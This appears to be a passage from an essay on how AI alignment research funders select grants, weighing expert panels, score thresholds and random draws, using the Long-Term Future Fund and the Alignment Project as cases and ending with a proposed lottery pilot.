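The history of interpretability also suggests that reviewers may share errors. Two leading teams pursued similar goals for years before both shifted away from them, so the specialists on a 2023 panel might all have overrated the approach. DeepMind's team does not call the older work useless, and says more ambitious goals might yet succeed with time and investment. But if the specialists did overrate the approach, adding more of them to the panel would not have corrected the error.

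### How alignment funders choose now

No AI safety funder is known to have used or proposed a draw. Most rely on a few people who know the field well.

The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that makes many small grants, described its method in *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023). One fund manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5, and other managers may add scores. The fund approves the grant if the average score exceeds a threshold. In the year to March 2023, it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, averaging about $34,600. Another fund for reducing AI risk describes nearly the same procedure in *Our grantmaking process*, with a threshold between 2.5 and 3.

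The score an application needs to get funding from the Long-Term Future Fund depends on how much money the fund has. The threshold was 2.0 before November 2022, then 2.5, and 2.9 by August 2023. One fund manager described a typical borderline application, in which a recent graduate from a leading university wants to spend 6 to 12 months on a project that excites a mentor but not the fund's managers. The median application of this kind would have scored just above 2.0, so the fund would have approved it in October 2022 but rejected it a few months later.

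Small differences between managers can matter as much. If three managers score an application 3, 3 and 2.5, the average is 2.83 and the application misses the 2.9 threshold. Another half-point from the third manager would win the grant. The fund already scores most carefully near its threshold, and has published examples of borderline applications in *The Grant Decision Boundary* (2024). It could add a tie-break draw with little extra work if it first collected applications into batches.

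The Survival and Flourishing Fund allows for more disagreement among evaluators. Several recommenders evaluate the applicants, discuss them and enter their judgments into a simulation. Each donor then decides how far to defer to each recommender. A proposal that only one recommender likes can still win money if a donor trusts that person, which makes the method similar to a golden ticket.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and its technical advisers chose the research areas for a 2025 call for proposals worth about $40 million. It welcomed requests of many sizes, from credits for using AI models to start-up money for new organisations.

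Critics complain that the main AI safety funders judge grants too informally. They say funders make many decisions, particularly on AI governance, without a written rubric that gives points for each criterion, so applicants don't know what standard they have to meet. Funders also get little feedback on which past decisions were right. The complaint applies less to the score thresholds described above, though applicants can't tell from a threshold what earns a 3 instead of a 2.

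A funder would still need written criteria if it used a draw. It must decide which proposals may enter before it can hold a fair draw, and applicants whose proposals are excluded will want to know why.

### How the Alignment Project chose 60 grants

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a coalition of governments, companies and charities. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute reported that new partners had raised the project's funding from over £15 million to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

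The institute set out the procedure in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025). Applicants first sent an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and 200 on the budget. They also listed their five most relevant research outputs. Assessors considered five questions:

| Criterion | What assessors looked for |
|---|---|
| Relevance | A well-defined problem that fits the project's aims |
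| Feasibility | Clear objectives and methods, with a realistic budget and timetable |
| Innovation | Originality beyond small improvements to existing work |
| Actionability | Tangible outputs and a route to their use |
| Team | The expertise, track record and resources to deliver |

Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to write a full proposal with a research sponsor, who helped them improve the plan. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, and the sponsors did not sit on the panel that judged the proposals. Each funder in the coalition could also score proposals by its own criteria.

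The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with grants averaging roughly £450,000. About one in eight applications reached the shortlist, and 59% of those received a grant. Of about 740 unsuccessful applications, only 41 failed at the second stage.

A draw at the last stage could therefore have affected only the 101 shortlisted proposals. Even if the institute had picked all 60 winners at random from the shortlist, about 36 of the actual winners would have won anyway. Using different assessors at the first stage might have changed the outcome more. If two teams of assessors agreed only as much as the NeurIPS committees did, their shortlists of 101 would have fewer than half their proposals in common.

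The screening criteria may also work against preparadigmatic research. A mathematician who wants to define what it would mean for an AI system to accept correction may not know whether a useful definition exists, so she will struggle to list tangible outputs and explain how they would be used. The New Zealand screen has only a few criteria, and one of them requires ideas to be potentially transformative.

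But the Alignment Project did not exclude theory. Its winners include economists such as Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and information shape incentives and will apply this work to AI systems. Other projects come from mathematics, learning theory and cognitive science. Only rejection rates for each research area would show whether theoretical proposals failed the screen unusually often.

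### Where a draw could enter

The table compares six ways to choose 60 grants from 800 applications. All six produce 101 full proposals, so sponsors and expert reviewers have about the same amount of work under each. The last two columns give the winners' average value, in standard deviations above the average application, under the normal model used earlier. In the first of these columns, scores at both stages correlate at 0.3 with value. In the second, the correlation is 0.1 for the short expression of interest and 0.5 for the full proposal.

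| Method | Applications facing a draw | Both stages equally informative | Full proposals more informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlist 101, panel picks 60 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Shortlist 101, panel picks 50, draw 10 from the next 20 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Shortlist 101, draw 60 | 101 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Shortlist the best 60, draw 41 more from the next 340, panel picks 60 | 340 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Reject half, draw 101 from the other 400, panel picks 60 | 400 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
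| Draw 101 from all 800, panel picks 60 | 800 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

A tie-break draw does almost no harm in either case, but it changes very little. Drawing all 60 winners from the shortlist is a poor choice if full proposals are more informative, because it discards the panel's judgment of proposals that applicants and sponsors have just spent four weeks preparing.

A draw for places on the shortlist looks more promising. In the fourth method, assessors choose their 60 favourites, reject the bottom half, and enter the other 340 applicants in a draw that gives each a 12% chance of writing a full proposal. The panel still judges every proposal it funds. If the short forms give assessors little information, this method reduces the winners' average value by only about 6%. If both stages are equally informative, the reduction is about 12%.

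The fourth method could be better than it looks, because the model ignores prejudices that reviewers share. If assessors mark down unfamiliar approaches, many of the proposals they undervalue will be among the 340. A few of these would reach sponsors and expert reviewers who have more time to understand them. The model also leaves out how much sponsors improve a proposal. A quick screen can miss a rough idea that would benefit a lot from four weeks of help.

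The institute could find out which case is closer to the truth without holding a draw. A second team could score 200 of the old expressions of interest, which would show how much the first screen depended on who read each one. Comparing first-stage and final scores would be less useful, since only shortlisted proposals have both. A small draw from the rejected applications would supply some of the missing final scores.

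### Separate draws for rival approaches

A single draw favours whichever approach attracts the most proposals. To prevent this, the institute could hold a separate draw for each research area. Its *Our priority research areas* already groups questions by discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and applicants had to say which area their proposal mainly addressed.

However, discipline may be the wrong way to group proposals. Two interpretability researchers can disagree about whether anyone should try to reverse-engineer a model, and an economist and a computer scientist may share assumptions about future AI systems. A funder that doesn't want all its grants to depend on one assumption should group proposals by theory of change, as the Shallow Review does.

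Equal shares would also give applicants very unequal odds. Suppose the 340 applicants in the fourth method come from five approaches, and the funder gives each approach eight of the 41 places, with one left over. A proposal would have an 8% chance if its approach had 100 proposals and an 80% chance if it had ten. Many applicants would then say their work belonged to the smaller group.

A smaller reserved share would reduce that temptation. The funder could draw three proposals from each approach, then the remaining 26 from everyone left. A proposal's chance of being drawn would be about 11% in the large approach and 36% in the small one. Applicants would still gain by relabelling their work, so the funder would have to check the labels.

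Reviewers who know an approach should screen its proposals, since outsiders may reject them for using unfamiliar methods. But specialists have an interest in declaring their own field's work fundable. Adding one outsider to each group of reviewers would help, as would returning reserved places to the common draw if too few proposals pass.

### Proposals that could do harm

A weak biology project usually wastes only money, but an alignment project can do harm, because research that helps people control a model may also make the model more capable. For example, the skills a model needs to find and repair software flaws also help attackers exploit them. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab invited research on whether training could improve defensive skills more than offensive ones, but a failed attempt could produce a better hacking tool.

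A draw can pick a harmful proposal as easily as a safe one, so the funder needs to be able to veto proposals before the draw. The Long-Term Future Fund already refuses to fund projects it expects to do net harm, however much money it has. The other AI risk fund also worries about "safety-washing", meaning research that makes a dangerous system look safer than it is.

Giving every reviewer a veto would bring back the problem the draw was meant to solve. Suppose each of five reviewers independently recognises a dangerous proposal half the time and wrongly objects to a harmless one 5% of the time. If one objection is enough, the funder blocks 97% of dangerous proposals but also 23% of harmless ones. If two are required, it blocks 81% of dangerous proposals and 2% of harmless ones.

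If a proposal drew a single objection, the funder could send it to a separate safety reviewer, who would decide only whether it was too dangerous. The reviewer should give written reasons, because it is easy to say "this could speed up AI progress" about an approach one dislikes. Where the risk depends on how researchers publish their results, the funder could set conditions on publication and leave the proposal in the draw.

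### Large grants and teams

A draw suits small grants better than large ones. The Alignment Project's grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If its coalition drew lots among proposals of such different sizes, one £1 million winner could use up the money for 20 of the smallest grants, much as the first winner did at Leeds. A research organisation also can't keep its staff if their salaries depend on a new draw every year.

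Small grants have a different problem. They can take nearly as much work to assess as large ones. One contributor to the 2023 discussion calculated that Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant in 2022 was $239,000, compared with $19,000 at the Long-Term Future Fund. He suggested that a well-known organisation might get $1 million more easily than an individual would get $10,000, because both grants take similar administrative effort and funders already trust the organisation. Open Philanthropy staff reportedly said they had too few qualified people to assess AI safety grants.

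A funder could therefore use a draw for first grants to individuals and small teams, and judge later requests by what the recipients achieved with the money. Thinking Machines Lab's awards are a suitable size, at up to $50,000 in computing credits.

Whether a draw would help also depends on the balance between money and reviewers. A funder with enough money for every good proposal doesn't need a draw, as New Zealand found in 2016 and 2018. Alignment funders were often in that position before 2023, when they told the post's author that applications had begun to exceed the money available. If new donors now give faster than funders can hire assessors, a draw would help only if it replaced some of the assessment.

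### A few informed funders

Some alignment researchers would rather rely on people with unusually good judgment than on panels or chance. In the 2023 discussion, one participant argued that funders' understanding of the field is a key variable. Another expected a large inflow of public money to make things worse, because many people would start projects that were only nominally about alignment, soon outnumber the serious researchers, and judge one another's work by standards unrelated to its usefulness.

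This is a serious objection to drawing among all applicants. If 90% of proposals are useless and reviewers cannot recognise them, a draw will give about 90% of its grants to useless work. An informed funder who can identify even some of the useful proposals would do much better.

It is hard to know who is informed. The experts in the forecasting studies did little better than chance at picking successful ideas, and DeepMind's researchers, among the leading specialists in their field, concluded that they had made "significant tactical errors" in their own choice of research. These examples show that expertise does not guarantee good judgment, though some people may still have it.

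Several informed funders can correct one another's mistakes if they disagree and have separate money. The Alignment Project's coalition allows some of this, since each funder may apply its own criteria. But in 2023 most people in the field seemed to get their money from Open Philanthropy, directly or through other funds. When one organisation pays for most of a field, its blind spots affect nearly everyone in it. A small draw gives applicants whom that organisation overlooks another chance of funding.

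### If there is little time

Some researchers expect AI systems to become dangerously capable within a few years. They may see little point in exploring ideas that take a decade to develop, or in running an experiment on grant selection if the results would arrive too late to use.

Short timelines do not clearly favour panels, however. A funder with ten years can test one approach before moving on to the next, but one with only two years has to support several at once, which makes variety more valuable. A funder can also use the screen to remove projects that would finish too late. Because reviewers disagree about how much time is left, the funder might set aside a small share of its money for slower work.

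A draw can also save some time. Under the Alignment Project's original timetable, applicants would have waited 8 to 10 weeks from the first deadline to the final decision, including 3 to 5 weeks for the last assessment. If reviewers only checked full proposals for safety and basic quality before the draw, they might finish in one week. That would save up to a month, but it would reduce the role of expert judgment at the stage where the table suggests it may be most useful.

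### A pilot with 60 grants

The institute originally expected to open another round in summer 2026. It now says on *The Alignment Project* website that it is unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A smaller scheme, such as the institute's Challenge Fund, would suit a pilot better. The fund, described in *Grants*, has offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project through the same two stages.

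Suppose the institute offers 60 one-year grants of £50,000, at a cost of £3 million. It receives 800 short applications, and reviewers apply the safety veto and select the 150 they consider fundable. Staff then split these at random into two groups of 75. A panel picks 30 winners from one group, and staff draw 30 by lot from the other. As at the Volkswagen Foundation, winners do not learn how the institute chose them.

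A random split gives the panel and the draw equally good proposals to choose from and ensures that no project wins both ways. The institute should publish the rules and its planned analysis before anyone applies. Before applicants know the result, it should also ask all 150 of them for permission to follow their work.

No single outcome would capture the value of alignment research, so the pilot needs several:

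- After 18 months, reviewers from rival schools of thought rate what each project produced, without knowing how it was selected.
- Independent researchers check whether the main result holds up, using a benchmark where a suitable one exists.
- Staff record whether an AI developer or another research team has used the work.
- A follow-up survey records whether each applicant, funded or not, still works on alignment.

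The pilot could not settle whether panels choose better projects than a draw. By the formula that Stafford and colleagues used, 30 projects in each group give a 90% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.84 standard deviations. If the panel's scores correlate at 0.3 with project value, the best 30 of 75 by score would average 0.29 standard deviations above projects chosen by a draw. The pilot would have about a 20% chance of detecting that difference. A 90% chance would require 250 projects in each group, or more than eight such rounds, and more if the ratings were noisy.

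The effect of winning a grant might be easier to see. The draw would produce 30 winners and 45 losers who differ only by luck. If half of the losers still worked on alignment after 18 months, the pilot would have a 90% chance of detecting a rise to about 83% among the winners, but it would miss a rise to 60%. A rise to 83% is large but plausible for people who need the money to enter the field.

Measuring reviewer agreement requires no follow-up. If a second panel scored all 150 proposals, the institute could estimate the correlation between the two panels' scores to within about 0.15. It would know within weeks whether its reviewers' scores were mostly noise. It could also run a shadow experiment to see which research approaches a lottery would fund more often than the panel did.

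The panel could score the drawn group too and keep the scores sealed until the projects finish. Because the draw ignores those scores, the funded projects could include both good and mediocre proposals from the 150 that passed the screen, and the institute could then compare their scores with their results. With 30 funded projects, a true correlation of 0.3 between scores and results might appear as anything from about −0.07 to 0.60. Several funders could narrow that range by using the same scoring form and combining their results.
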